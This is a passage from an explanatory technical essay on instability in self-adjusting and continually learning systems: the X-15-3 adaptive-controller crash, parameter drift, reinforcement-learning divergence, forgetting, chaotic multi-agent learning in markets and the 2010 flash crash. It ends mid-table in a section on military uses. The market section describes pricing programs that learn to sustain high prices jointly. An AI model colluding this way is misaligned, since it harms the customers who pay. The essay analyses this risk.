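The controller therefore probably removed the last chance of surviving the accident, though it did not start it. Barshi and colleagues attribute the first failure to the probe, whose motor nobody had tested under high-altitude conditions. They conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the faults appeared, and that the limit cycle would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control. NASA (2015) adds that the three X-15s had different instrument panels and slightly different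 emergency procedures, and that the critical instrument did not show which mode it was in. Engineers knew about the limit cycle and had considered it harmless.

Accounts differ on how the controller contributed to the break-up. According to the 1971 report, the controller's commands exceeded what the actuators could deliver, so the aircraft lost its damping and the motions left over from the spin continued until they exceeded its structural limits. Barshi and colleagues instead attribute the damage to the controller, through the loads that its rapid oscillation produced. Either way, the controller's gain was too high for the denser air.

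A limit cycle of this kind is hard to find in simulated flights, because it may appear only for certain gains and sizes of movement. The classical method is describing function analysis, in which engineers treat a saturated actuator as a component whose effective gain and delay depend on the size of the swing, then look for a size at which the swing repeats unchanged. Jeb Orr, one of the engineers who reviewed the accident, told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation today might not have found this case.

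### Could a better adaptive controller have saved it?

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand surface that controls pitch and roll, starting 80 seconds in. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spinning dive. The adaptive gain also entered a limit cycle.

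Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design, which measured more of the aircraft's motion, allowed for the actuators' limits, and added adaptive corrections to a conventional controller. With the same fault, the simulated aircraft completed its flight almost as well as it did without the fault. They conclude that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have been safe.

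That conclusion is too strong. The 80% loss is an assumption about the electrical fault's effect, and the real disturbance ended at 10:33:53, eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin, and it did not include a pilot misreading an instrument. The new design differed from the old one in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from its better rule for adapting. It does show that an adaptive controller need not fail under a fault of this size. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) presents a later version of the analysis, with a controller based on Lyapunov's method.

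*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. The lack of others is somewhat reassuring, although few crewed vehicles may have had such a controller. The crash is the clearest case so far of a system in real use whose self-adjustment contributed to a death through dynamic instability. The oscillation in the X-15-3 sustained itself, unlike the error that merely accumulated in the Patriot's clock at Dhahran. But the X-15-3's MH-96 controller adjusted only a few gains by a fixed rule, so the accident is weak evidence of how often a large neural network would fail in this way.

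### Rohrs's counterexample

In the 1970s, control theorists began to look for adaptive rules that they could prove stable. A typical proof starts with the gap $e$ between the machine's actual and desired response, and the error $\phi$ in one adaptive setting:

$$\dot e = -a e + \phi\,\omega + d, \qquad \dot\phi = -\gamma\, e\,\omega.$$

A dot means rate of change. The gap closes at rate $a$ if left alone, $\omega$ is the signal that the setting multiplies, $\gamma$ is the speed of adaptation and $d$ is an outside disturbance. The energy-like quantity that Lyapunov's method needs is here $V = \tfrac12 e^2 + \phi^2/2\gamma$. The terms containing $\phi$ cancel, which leaves

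$$\dot V = -a e^2 + e\,d.$$

Without a disturbance, $V$ can only fall or stay level, so neither the gap nor the setting can grow without limit. A disturbance can make $V$ rise whenever the gap is smaller than $|d|/a$. The setting may then steadily worsen while the gap, which is all an operator sees, stays small.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, considered this weakness together with another one. Every real machine has some fast behaviour that its designer's equations leave out, such as the bending of a wing or the lag of a motor. They showed that a small, regular disturbance in the measured output, at any frequency, can make the adaptive settings grow without limit. The controller then reacts more and more strongly until it excites the omitted fast behaviour and the machine goes out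 of control. Commands that oscillate at certain frequencies can have the same effect.

A simplified controller shows how the two weaknesses work together. At every step it corrects a fraction $h$ of the error it measures, and it raises $h$ while errors persist:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - h_t\,y_{t-2}, \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t + 0.01\,y_t^2,$$

where $y$ is the measured error, which differs from the true one by 0.1 in a random direction. The designer doesn't know about the delay of two steps, and so believes that any $h$ below 2 is safe. The real limit is 0.618, as it was for labels that arrive two updates late.

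Suppose that $h$ starts at 0.2, which is quite safe. Even if the controller removed the true error completely, the noise would still add an average of $0.01 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0001$ to $h$ at each step. Because nothing lowers $h$, it passes 0.618 within about 4,200 steps, or seven minutes for a controller that acts ten times a second. The error then grows and raises $h$ faster, which makes the error grow faster still. Without the delay, the controller would stay stable for longer, but $h$ would keep rising towards 2.

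In his thesis, Rohrs concluded that none of the adaptive algorithms he had considered could be used with confidence, because they were very likely to become unstable. This caused years of argument. The journal that published the 1985 paper printed it with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström, because of the research it had already prompted. Anderson, in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory*, later described the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. It does not disqualify them all, since researchers have built adaptive controllers that stabilise Rohrs's own example, including the one in *Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples*. But the slow drift of adaptive settings is a real mechanism, which Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe as a new kind of instability that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed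 settings.

### Repairs and their price

The usual repairs limit when or how far the settings can change. The table applies three of them to the simplified controller.

| Repair | Effect on the example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone: ignore measured errors below 0.3 | $h$ stops rising once only noise is left | The controller cannot learn from small errors that are real |
| Leakage: shrink $h$ by 0.1% at every step | $h$ settles near 0.1 | If 0.2 was the right value, the controller loses half of it |
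| Projection: never let $h$ exceed 0.5 | $h$ stops at 0.5, inside the true limit | Someone must know a safe range in advance, and the best setting may lie outside it |

By the formula for $\dot V$, $V$ can rise only when the gap is smaller than $|d|/a$, so the controller should stop adapting in that range, the dead zone. To set the range, engineers must estimate an upper limit on the disturbance. If their estimate is too low, the drift returns, and if it is too high, the controller stops learning much of what it could learn safely.

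A less obvious drawback of leakage is that it keeps pulling the settings towards zero when the errors are small and there is little to learn from, so a long quiet period can erase something the controller has learned and will need in the next storm. Dydek and colleagues avoid this in their first redesign by applying the pull only when the settings reach a known maximum size. This combines leakage with projection, but the maximum must still be known.

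*Persistent excitation* addresses a different problem. Ordinary operation may not provide enough information to determine a controller's settings. Suppose a controller multiplies each of two signals by a separate setting and adds the results. In steady flight both signals equal 1, so the output depends only on the sum of the settings. Settings of 3 and −1 give an output of 2, as do 103 and −101. Noise can push the controller from the first pair towards the second without any visible error. If the second signal then rises to 1.1, the first pair gives 1.9 and the second pair gives −8.1.

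Inputs prevent this drift if they vary enough to distinguish the two settings. To produce that variation, someone has to disturb the machine on purpose and accept some harm. A hospital does the same when it withholds an alert from a few random patients to keep its data informative. The disturbance must also avoid frequencies at which the designer's equations are wrong, or it may cause the failure that Rohrs and colleagues described.

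Engineers can also add a Lyapunov-based monitor to a learning flight controller. The monitor tracks a quantity like $V$ and, if that quantity rises more than expected disturbances can explain, stops the learning or hands control to a fixed controller. But $V$ includes $\phi$, the error in the setting, which nobody can measure in flight. A monitor that tracks only the visible gap $e$ would warn late about a slow drift, because the gap stays small until near the end. Limits on the learned settings would also help.

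NASA returned to adaptive control for the Space Launch System, its large Moon rocket. Engineers kept a fixed-gain controller and added a simple adaptive part that strengthens the response when the rocket strays too far from its path and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013 they tested it over more than 100 trajectories on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's slower motion. NASA judged the algorithm mature enough to include in the rocket's planned design. This is good evidence that a small, well-understood adaptive system can be stable, though few learning systems in hospitals or banks are as simple.

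### Runaway values in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring rewards. Many programs estimate the value of each situation, or state. A state's value is the total reward the program can expect from there onwards, with each step of delay making a reward count for slightly less, by a factor called the discount.

A standard example has only two states and one adjustable number, $w$. The program estimates the value of the first state as $w$ and that of the second as $2w$. Moving from the first to the second brings no reward, and there are no other rewards, so the correct value of $w$ is 0.

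After each move, the program compares its estimate for the first state, $w$, with a target, which is the discounted estimate for the second. With a discount of 0.99 the target is $0.99 \times 2w = 1.98w$, so the first estimate looks too low by $0.98w$. With a step size of 0.1, the program corrects a tenth of this:

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(1.98w - w) = 1.098\,w.$$

The correction raises the first estimate, but because both states share $w$, it raises the target by almost twice as much. Each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098, which is the loop gain. After 100 updates on this one transition, $w$ is about 11,500 times its starting value, even though every reward the program received was correct. A smaller step size does not stop the growth, just as it did not help the bank whose predictions pushed up its own defaults. With a step size of 0.01, $w$ still doubles about every 71 updates, instead of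 every 7.

Three ingredients together permit this, and researchers call the combination the "deadly triad".

- *Function approximation*: states share parameters, so a change to one estimate changes others.
- *Bootstrapping*: the program learns from its own later estimates instead of waiting for the actual rewards.
- *Off-policy learning*: the data do not contain states in the proportions in which the program would meet them if it followed the behaviour it is learning about.

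Removing any one of the three stops the runaway in this example. If each state had its own number, the first state's number would settle at 0.99 times the second's. If the program waited for the actual reward of zero, each update would multiply $w$ by 0.9.

To see the effect of the third ingredient, suppose that the second state leads to the end of the task with no reward. An update there has a target of zero and multiplies $w$ by 0.6. A program that follows the whole path makes one update of each kind, so $w$ changes by a factor of $1.098 \times 0.6 \approx 0.66$ each time and soon shrinks towards zero. It still shrinks if the program makes five updates at the first state for every one at the second, but it grows if the program makes six. A learner that trains on stored records from a hospital or a power plant may have no control over this ratio.

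Each remedy has a drawback. A program that stores a separate value for every state cannot generalise to states it hasn't visited. Waiting for actual rewards makes learning slower and noisier, and may be impractical when the outcome is years away. Learning only from the current behaviour wastes old data, and in a dangerous setting it also means trying out unfinished behaviour on real patients or machines.

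A common compromise is to compute the target from an older copy of the estimates and refresh the copy only occasionally. In the example, if the program refreshes the copy every 100 updates, $w$ grows by a factor of only 1.98 between refreshes instead of 11,500. The loop gain per refresh is still above 1, so $w$ still runs away, only more slowly. Other algorithms change the update rule itself. One reduces the squared difference between estimate and target while allowing for the effect of $w$ on both, which multiplies $w$ by about 0.904 at each update. This is stable here, but when the next state is partly random, the simple form of the method can settle on wrong values.

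### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network learns something new. It can happen even when the network has room for both the old abilities and the new one. Suppose a model has two parameters, and its output on a task is the sum of the parameters that task uses. Task A uses both parameters, and the output should be 2. Task B uses only the first, and the output should be 0. Setting the first parameter to 0 and the second to 2 would satisfy both tasks.

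A model with two parameters, both starting at 0, can lose an old skill when it learns a new one. If task A requires the parameters to add up to 2, learning it changes both equally, so they end at 1 and 1. If task B requires the first parameter to be 0, learning it lowers that parameter to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The model's answer for task A is now 1 instead of 2, and the data for task B does not show this error. If the model alternates between the tasks, its error on task A after each round falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. This is why replay, which mixes old examples with new ones, works. But replay requires storing the old examples, and it slows adaptation when the old answers are no longer correct. Other methods penalise changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, which protects old skills but leaves less freedom to learn new ones.

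Loss of plasticity is the opposite problem, in which the network keeps what it has learned but becomes worse at learning anything new. Researchers test for it by giving a network a long series of tasks and checking whether it learns the later ones as well as a fresh network does. One cause is that neurons can get stuck at zero. A common kind of artificial neuron outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the input always lies between 0 and 1 and earlier training has left the neuron subtracting 2 from it. The result is always negative, so the output is always zero. A small change to the neuron's parameters doesn't change the output, so training gets no signal for adjusting them. If each new task silenced 1% of the neurons still working, half of them would be silent after 69 tasks.

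One remedy is to pull all the weights slightly towards zero, which resembles leakage in adaptive control. Another is to replace neurons that contribute little with new ones with random weights. This needs care in a medical system, because a neuron that responds only to a rare disease may look idle most of the time. A team can also train a new network from scratch on all its data, which restores plasticity but amounts to periodic retraining.

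Neither problem is dynamic instability in itself. When the model in the example learns task B, any two copies that differ only in the first parameter become identical. Removing this difference makes the update as stable as possible in that direction, and it is also how the update erases what the model knew. A silenced neuron's parameters do not change, so differences in them between copies neither grow nor shrink.

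Forgetting can still destabilise a larger loop, as it did when the sepsis alert learned only from last week's records. It also matters when a language model loses its safety training, even if nothing in the process is unstable. Loss of plasticity could make a loop safer for a while, since a system that barely changes can't spiral out of control, but it would also stop the system from correcting its mistakes. An operator who sees the updates shrink may think the system has settled on a good answer when it has only lost the ability to learn.

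### Disturbing the training on purpose

In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that performance alone doesn't show which learning rules are fragile. They disturbed systems between 20% and 40% of the way through training, for example by briefly enlarging the learning steps, adding noise to the parameters or distorting the rewards. They counted a run as stable if its performance returned to its earlier level within a limited time.

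The clearest result comes from a simulated running robot, on which Zhang and colleagues compared three reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3. All three were initially performing about equally well. A single brief increase in the size of the learning steps then made PPO collapse, and it never recovered, while SAC and TD3 kept learning. A team choosing between the algorithms by their earlier scores would have had no warning of this difference.

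The deadly triad does not explain this result, because SAC and TD3 combine all three ingredients and yet survived. PPO learns mainly from the data its current behaviour has just produced. A plausible explanation is that one bad update made the robot behave badly, leaving PPO with only bad behaviour to learn from, while SAC and TD3 could still draw on stored experience. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that the randomness SAC encourages in its actions helps keep it out of fragile states, though TD3 does not reward randomness in the same way. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

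The evidence for language models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues state that leading models are exceptionally fragile during training, but their evidence is other developers' reports of trouble training GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA. Their own tests used versions of GPT-2 with 124 to 774 million parameters, which are very small and old by current standards. They also present randomness as stabilising both kinds of learning, but in language models they measure how closely the learning steps agree with one another, and close agreement means less randomness.

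A third finding would be useful to operators if it held up in real use. Zhang and colleagues trained a monitor on several signals from the learning process in undisturbed runs, and found that its readings moved away from normal before performance collapsed. They found this by analysing past runs whose outcomes they already knew, and they say that the monitor does not predict failures. To make it a warning system, someone would have to run it on live systems and measure how often it gives false alarms and how much time it leaves to stop the updates.

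## Several learning systems reacting to one another, as in financial markets

A learning system in a market reacts in large part to the behaviour of other learning systems. A system that is stable when it learns alone can become unstable when the others learn too.

For example, two funds might each run a program that estimates what a share is worth. From its own data, each program halves its error every day. But it also learns from the share price, which the other fund's trades influence, so each dollar of error in one estimate adds 60 cents to the other estimate the next day. If the errors are $x_t$ and $y_t$,

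$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + 0.6\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.5\,y_t + 0.6\,x_t.$$

If one fund locks its program, the other fund's program has a loop gain of 0.5 and settles. If both programs keep learning and start a dollar too high, they are $1.10 too high the next day and $1.21 the day after, a joint loop gain of 1.1. Neither fund would discover this by testing its program on recorded prices, because those prices don't react to what the program does.

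Testing the programs in pairs may not reveal the problem either. With eleven funds, each dollar of error in one program's estimate might add only 6 cents to each of the other ten. Any two programs have a joint gain of 0.56 and settle, but all eleven have a gain of $0.5 + 10 \times 0.06 = 1.1$, so their errors grow. In *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lecture slides from the London School of Economics, Danielsson (2024) warns of this kind of loop, in which AI systems learn from the visible results of one another's decisions and pass on their errors.

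### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Competition can produce instability even without shared errors. Suppose fund A sells a large block of shares every day, in the morning or the afternoon, and fund B profits if it guesses which. Each fund's best strategy is to choose morning or afternoon with equal probability. Let $x$ be the amount by which A's chance of selling in the morning exceeds one half, and $y$ the amount by which B's chance of guessing "morning" exceeds one half. B's expected profit is a constant plus a positive multiple of $xy$, and A loses what B gains.

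Each program now follows its own gradient, the direction in which its own result improves fastest, with step size $\eta$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\,x_t.$$

When B starts to favour mornings, A moves its sales to the afternoon, B follows, and A moves back. The pair circles the equilibrium at $(0,0)$. Each step is a straight line at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so it ends slightly outside the circle on which it began. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by exactly $1+\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% a step and doubles in 139 steps. A full lap takes 63 steps, and each lap is 37% wider than the last.

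Zhang and Yu (2019) prove in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* that simultaneous gradient steps diverge in every game of this form, whatever the step size. Smaller steps only slow the divergence; with a step size of 0.01, the distance from equilibrium doubles in about 13,900 steps. In the example, the distance eventually stops growing because a probability cannot exceed 1, but by then both funds have become highly predictable at any given moment.

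Several changes to the rule stop the growth. The table gives their effect in this game with a step size of 0.1.

| Rule | Distance multiplied per step by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both update at once | 1.005 | doubles every 139 steps |
| They take turns | 1 on average | circles without settling |
| Each takes a trial step first | 0.995 | halves every 139 steps |
| Each extrapolates from its last two gradients | 0.995 | halves every 137 steps |
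| Both update at once and forget 1% per step | 0.995 | halves every 139 steps |

Taking turns helps because B responds to A's new position instead of its old one. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that this keeps the distance bounded if the steps are not too large. It also notes that engineers update the two networks in turn when they train generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

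In the trial-step method, known as extragradient, each player computes where both players would be after an ordinary step, then returns to its starting point and steps in the direction that would be best from there. The "optimistic" method extrapolates with less computation, by doubling the current gradient and subtracting the previous one. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves that this method brings the players close to equilibrium in games like this one, where the plain rule diverges. Forgetting is the same as leakage in adaptive control and has the same drawback of shrinking each setting slightly towards zero at every step, even if the setting was right.

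Many training methods use momentum to speed up learning. Zhang and Yu show that in this setting, momentum never leads to convergence when the players update simultaneously. They also show that when the players take turns, it leads to convergence only if at least one player's momentum is negative, meaning that the player partly reverses its last step.

But in a market, nobody can make rivals take turns, and the guarantees above assume that both sides follow the same kind of rule. Forgetting is more practical because one side can do it alone. If A forgets 2% per step and B forgets nothing, the distance still halves about every 138 steps, though forgetting less than 1% would not be enough to shrink it.

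### Averages that look healthy

Two learners can keep circling an equilibrium while their *average* behaviour approaches it. Having them update in turn, rather than simultaneously, began as a practical trick in programs that solve large games. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) explains part of its success. The paper proves that if every move has some chance of being played at equilibrium, and the steps are small, the gap between average play and equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds. The known guarantee for simultaneous updates is $1/\sqrt{T}$. Under these guarantees, getting ten times closer takes ten times as many rounds with alternating updates and a hundred times as many with simultaneous ones.

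Convergence of the average strategy is useful for solving a poker game, where the average can be used at the end. It is less useful in a market, where a fund takes its losses on the day they occur. A fund with twice the right exposure on Monday and none on Tuesday has the right exposure on average, but a crash on Monday still costs it twice as much as it would have at the right exposure.

### Chaos in simple and complicated games

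Learners can also become unpredictable without diverging. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players learning rock-paper-scissors, each gradually playing a move more often if it had done better than average. They varied how much one player won from the other in a tie. When a tie was worth nothing, the players' strategies followed regular orbits around the equilibrium. When it was worth 0.25, three of the five starting points for which they report Lyapunov exponents led to chaos, and when it was worth 0.5, four did. The largest exponent was about 0.062, which means that the gap between two nearly identical runs doubled about every 11 units of model time.

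Regular and chaotic orbits lay so close together that nobody could predict which kind an arbitrary starting point would lead to. The players never approached equilibrium. Their payoffs averaged the same as at equilibrium but varied more from step to step. Sato and colleagues suggest that chaos may survive among intelligent players because it makes their opponents hard to predict. If one player's learning followed a regular pattern, the other could exploit it.

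Is this a peculiarity of rock-paper-scissors? Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated games at random, each with two players and 50 possible moves. The players learned by a method that experimental economists have found to be a reasonable approximation of how people learn. Each player keeps a score $Q_i$ for every move $i$ and plays it with probability $x_i$:

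$$x_i(t) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i(t)}}{\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k(t)}}, \qquad Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + \pi_i(t),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the move's expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy. The memory loss $\alpha$ is the share of the old score that the player forgets each round. The intensity of choice $\beta$ determines how strongly the player favours moves with high scores.

Learning tended to settle when players forgot quickly and one player's gain was close to the other's loss, and to become chaotic when players had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated. Some moves almost disappeared for long periods and then suddenly became common. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are impossible to learn by any method that relies on past data, because the play is too irregular to forecast.

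The finding about zero-sum games is consistent with the chaos in rock-paper-scissors because the players studied by Sato and colleagues forgot nothing. The theory in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) predicts that any memory loss makes learning settle in two-player zero-sum games with very many moves. In the example of the two funds, forgetting has to exceed a small threshold because it must also cancel the overshoot from each step. The model by Sanders and colleagues has no overshoot because it treats time as continuous.

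Adding players makes chaos much more common. For unrelated payoffs, Sanders and colleagues derive the condition for settling,

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e\,(p-1)},$$

where $p$ is the number of players and $e \approx 2.718$. The table shows what this means for an intensity of choice of 0.01.

| Players | Memory loss must exceed | Rounds until an old payoff counts half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 42 |
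| 3 | 2.3% | 29 |
| 11 | 5.2% | 13 |
| 101 | 16% | 4 |

In theory, when payoffs conflict, learning doesn't settle as the number of players goes to infinity, whatever the fixed ratio of memory loss to intensity of choice. When players have similar interests, a long memory tends to produce several stable fixed points instead of chaos, so the outcome depends on where the players start and may still be poor for everyone.

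These results apply to random games, which real markets are not. The theory also assumes an unlimited number of moves. Sanders and colleagues could check it by simulation only for two to five players, because a game with ten players and ten moves each requires a hundred billion random payoffs. With five players and four moves, the predicted boundary was only roughly right. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that chaos is possible even with two players and two moves each, but acknowledges that it is reasonable to question whether the algorithm resembles real learning and whether experiments could detect such chaos.

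### Too many learners making the same correction

Learners with similar interests can still behave chaotically if they react too strongly. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) analyses a large population choosing between two options, each of which becomes worse as more people choose it. The usual example is a choice between two roads, but two trading strategies that become less profitable as more funds adopt them have the same structure.

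If all funds learn at the same rate, the share $x$ that uses the first strategy changes by

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t}{x_t + (1-x_t)\,e^{a(x_t-b)}},$$

where $b$ is the equilibrium share and $a$ is the strength of the reaction. The loop gain at equilibrium is $1 - a\,b(1-b)$. When the two strategies are equally costly, $b = 0.5$ and the gain is $1 - a/4$. With $a = 5$ the gain is −0.25, and a small imbalance dies out quickly.

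The strength $a$ is proportional to the size of the population and also rises with the learning rate. If twice as many funds use the same two strategies, $a$ becomes 10 and the gain becomes −1.5, although no fund has changed its program. The share of funds in the first strategy then alternates between 86% and 14%. It still averages exactly 50%, but the average cost per fund is about 50% higher than at equilibrium.

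If the two strategies have different costs, fast enough learning leads to chaos. Bielawski and colleagues prove that this can happen even when agents start with different beliefs and learn at different rates. The average use of each strategy still converges to its equilibrium value, but the average cost stays above the equilibrium cost. In their simulations, some chaotic patterns cost less than regular cycles, so less predictable behaviour is not always more harmful. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) finds that memory loss can prevent chaos when all the agents are alike.

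Staggering the updates can also help. If only half of the funds with $a = 10$ update on any given day, the imbalance is multiplied by −0.25 instead of −1.5, and the total settles. Each fund still learns just as fast when it updates. Locking the programs of half the funds would have a similar effect, which suggests that a market may be stable when some funds use learning programs even if it would be unstable when all of them do.

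### From model games to real AI systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes destabilising dynamics among seven factors that can make groups of AI systems fail. These dynamics include cycles, chaos and phase transitions. In a phase transition, a small change, such as the arrival of a few new agents, abruptly changes the behaviour of the whole group. The doubling of the funds above would be one example, because the market is calm until $a$ passes 8 and oscillates afterwards.

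Hammond and colleagues also show how cycles can defeat the purpose of a market's rules. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders have no reason to misstate what an item is worth to them. They cite work by Paes Leme and others in which automated bidders keep adjusting to one another and fail to converge on honest bids.

Hammond and colleagues write that they know of no such chaotic dynamics in the frontier AI systems of the time, and that research has mostly covered small, abstract games with simple algorithms. They suggest that regulators could limit the size and frequency of updates or require systems to update at different times. The calculation with staggered funds supports staggering updates, at least when the danger is overshooting. Staggering would help less with the eleven funds that repeat one another's errors, since those errors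 grow without any overshoot.

### Correlated models, crowded positions and speed

Learning is only one way in which automated trading could make a market unstable. Three others are easy to confuse with it.

Correlated models make the same mistakes. If 100 programs each misjudge a share's value by about a dollar, and their errors are independent, their average estimate is off by about 10 cents. If half of the variance in each program's error comes from a model they share, the average estimate is off by about 71 cents. Hammond and colleagues warn that shared mistakes could become a serious problem if a handful of AI models make decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. But correlation alone is not dynamic instability, because a shared mistake can occur once and never grow.

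Crowded positions can create a feedback loop even among funds with different models. When one fund sells, the price falls, and other holders of the same share may have to sell to stay within their risk limits. If each $100 million of sales forces another $80 million, an initial sale of $100 million leads to total sales of $500 million. If each $100 million forces another $110 million, the sales keep growing until the funds have nothing left to sell or enough buyers appear. Fixed risk limits are enough to cause this dynamic instability in the market, even if none of the models is learning.

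The faster a system updates, the less time people have to react. With a loop gain of 1.1, the error that took about a year to pass 10% in a sepsis alert updated weekly would take less than a minute in a trading program updated every second. Hammond and colleagues point out that competition pushes firms towards faster programs, because slow traders lose to fast ones.

Automated traders can also make a market more stable. In the example where $100 million of sales force another $110 million, a program that buys underpriced shares might halve the fall in price. The initial sales would then force only $55 million more, and total sales would level off at about $222 million. A trading program could learn that such purchases are profitable, so continued learning might reduce the loop gain. But the damping lasts only if programs keep buying when prices fall sharply, and a program that has just lost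 money on such purchases may learn to stop making them.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to Hammond and colleagues, trading volume in those minutes was almost eight times that of the same time the day before. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell far faster than people can, accounted for much of the increase. Later studies concluded that these programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances between buyers and sellers, but did not cause it.

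The crash is good evidence that automated traders can worsen a fall in prices faster than people can respond, but it is poor evidence about continued learning, because programs with fixed rules can also form feedback loops. Hammond and colleagues call the crash a feedback loop between trading algorithms, but they do not attribute it to algorithms that changed their own parameters. To show that learning played a part, investigators would have to compare the programs with locked copies from before the crash.

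The difference would also affect the recovery. Exchanges temporarily halted trading during the crash. A halt interrupts the fall and gives people time to find buyers, and programs with fixed parameters resume with the same rules as before. But a halt would not undo parameter changes that a program had learned from the crash, so restoring its earlier version might also be necessary.

Real markets alternate between calm and turbulent periods, a pattern known as clustered volatility. Galla and Farmer found the same pattern in the payoffs of their chaotic games, and Sanders and colleagues found that it was stronger with more than two players. They suggest that it may be a general result of learning in complicated games. But bursts of news or forced selling could also make markets turbulent for a while, so the resemblance doesn't show that learning caused any particular event. The evidence that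 continued learning can make markets unstable therefore comes from mathematics and simulation, and no event in this account has been traced to continued learning.

### Stable prices that are too high

Stability could cause some of the harm that learning programs might do in a market. For example, two shops might let pricing programs choose between a high and a low price each day. The table gives the daily profits.

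| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop charges high** | 8 | 2 |
| **Shop charges low** | 10 | 5 |

On any single day, a shop earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does, so competition should leave both shops earning 5 a day. But both programs might learn to charge the high price unless the two prices differed the day before, in which case they charge the low price for one day. A shop that undercuts its rival would then earn 10 on the first day and 5 on the second, or 15 in total. It would have earned 16 over the two days by keeping its price high.

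Neither program has a reason to change, and customers keep paying the high price. If one program cuts its price by accident, both return to the high price two days later. The system is stable by the definition used for the sepsis alert, and a monitor for growing errors or oscillations would find nothing wrong. Hammond and colleagues therefore treat collusion as a separate kind of failure, in which agents cooperate although the public would prefer them to compete. The work they cite on colluding algorithms includes a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues.

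The example shows only that such a pair of rules would sustain itself. Whether programs learn such rules depends on how they explore, how much they remember and how many rivals they face. Instability could protect customers, since programs that never settle may be less able to jointly keep prices high. A regulator that made pricing programs more stable without checking their prices could make collusion easier.

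### Remembering a crisis

Danielsson's main concern about AI in finance is a lack of relevant data. Financial systems generate terabytes a day, but almost all of it describes ordinary conditions. He estimates that crises occur one year in 43. Each crisis also differs in detail from earlier ones, and people's reactions to stress can't be observed until it occurs. Danielsson concludes that AI has the least relevant data when its decisions matter most, which he calls "wrong way risk".

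Locked models can also lack data on crises, but continued learning can make this problem worse. If crises strike at random once every 43 years on average, a program that learns only from the latest ten years has about a 79% chance of having no crisis in its data. It would also eventually drop any crisis records it started with.

Long memories, the obvious remedy, made learning chaotic in the games studied by Galla and Farmer and by Sanders and colleagues. With the settings in the table of players above, two players must forget half of an old payoff within 42 rounds for their learning to stay stable, which is about two months if a round is a trading day. That may be far too short to include a past crisis.

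A firm could avoid this by keeping crisis records permanently and using them only to test a program or limit its positions, while letting the part that adapts to rivals forget quickly. But old records can mislead because, as Danielsson points out, firms and regulators change their behaviour after every crisis. Each firm can also examine only its own program, so the authorities would probably have to detect a joint gain above 1, and Danielsson judges them to be much slower than private firms to engage with AI.

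## Learning systems in weapons and in infrastructure

A fund's rivals want its money but rarely care what its program learns, whereas an enemy in war may try to make a weapon learn the wrong things. Power grids, factories and cooling plants mostly face slow physical change, which can mislead a learning system even when no enemy is interfering.

### What weapons could learn, and when

Armed forces publish little about how the software in their weapons changes after delivery, so outsiders can rarely tell which weapons, if any, adjust their own parameters in combat. EFF, an American digital-rights group, noted in a white paper from about 2018 that weapons with some limited automatic responses had been in service for decades. A gun that fires at anything approaching above a set speed responds automatically but doesn't learn, since it treats its thousandth target exactly as it treated its first.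 The Patriot battery at Dhahran ran a fixed program, and the X-15-3, which did adjust itself in flight, was a research aircraft, so neither was a weapon learning in combat.

The table lists possible rather than known uses of learning in three military tasks. Electronic warfare means jamming or deceiving an enemy's radar and radio.

| Task | What could change during a mission | What a team could retrain between missions |
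|---|---|---|
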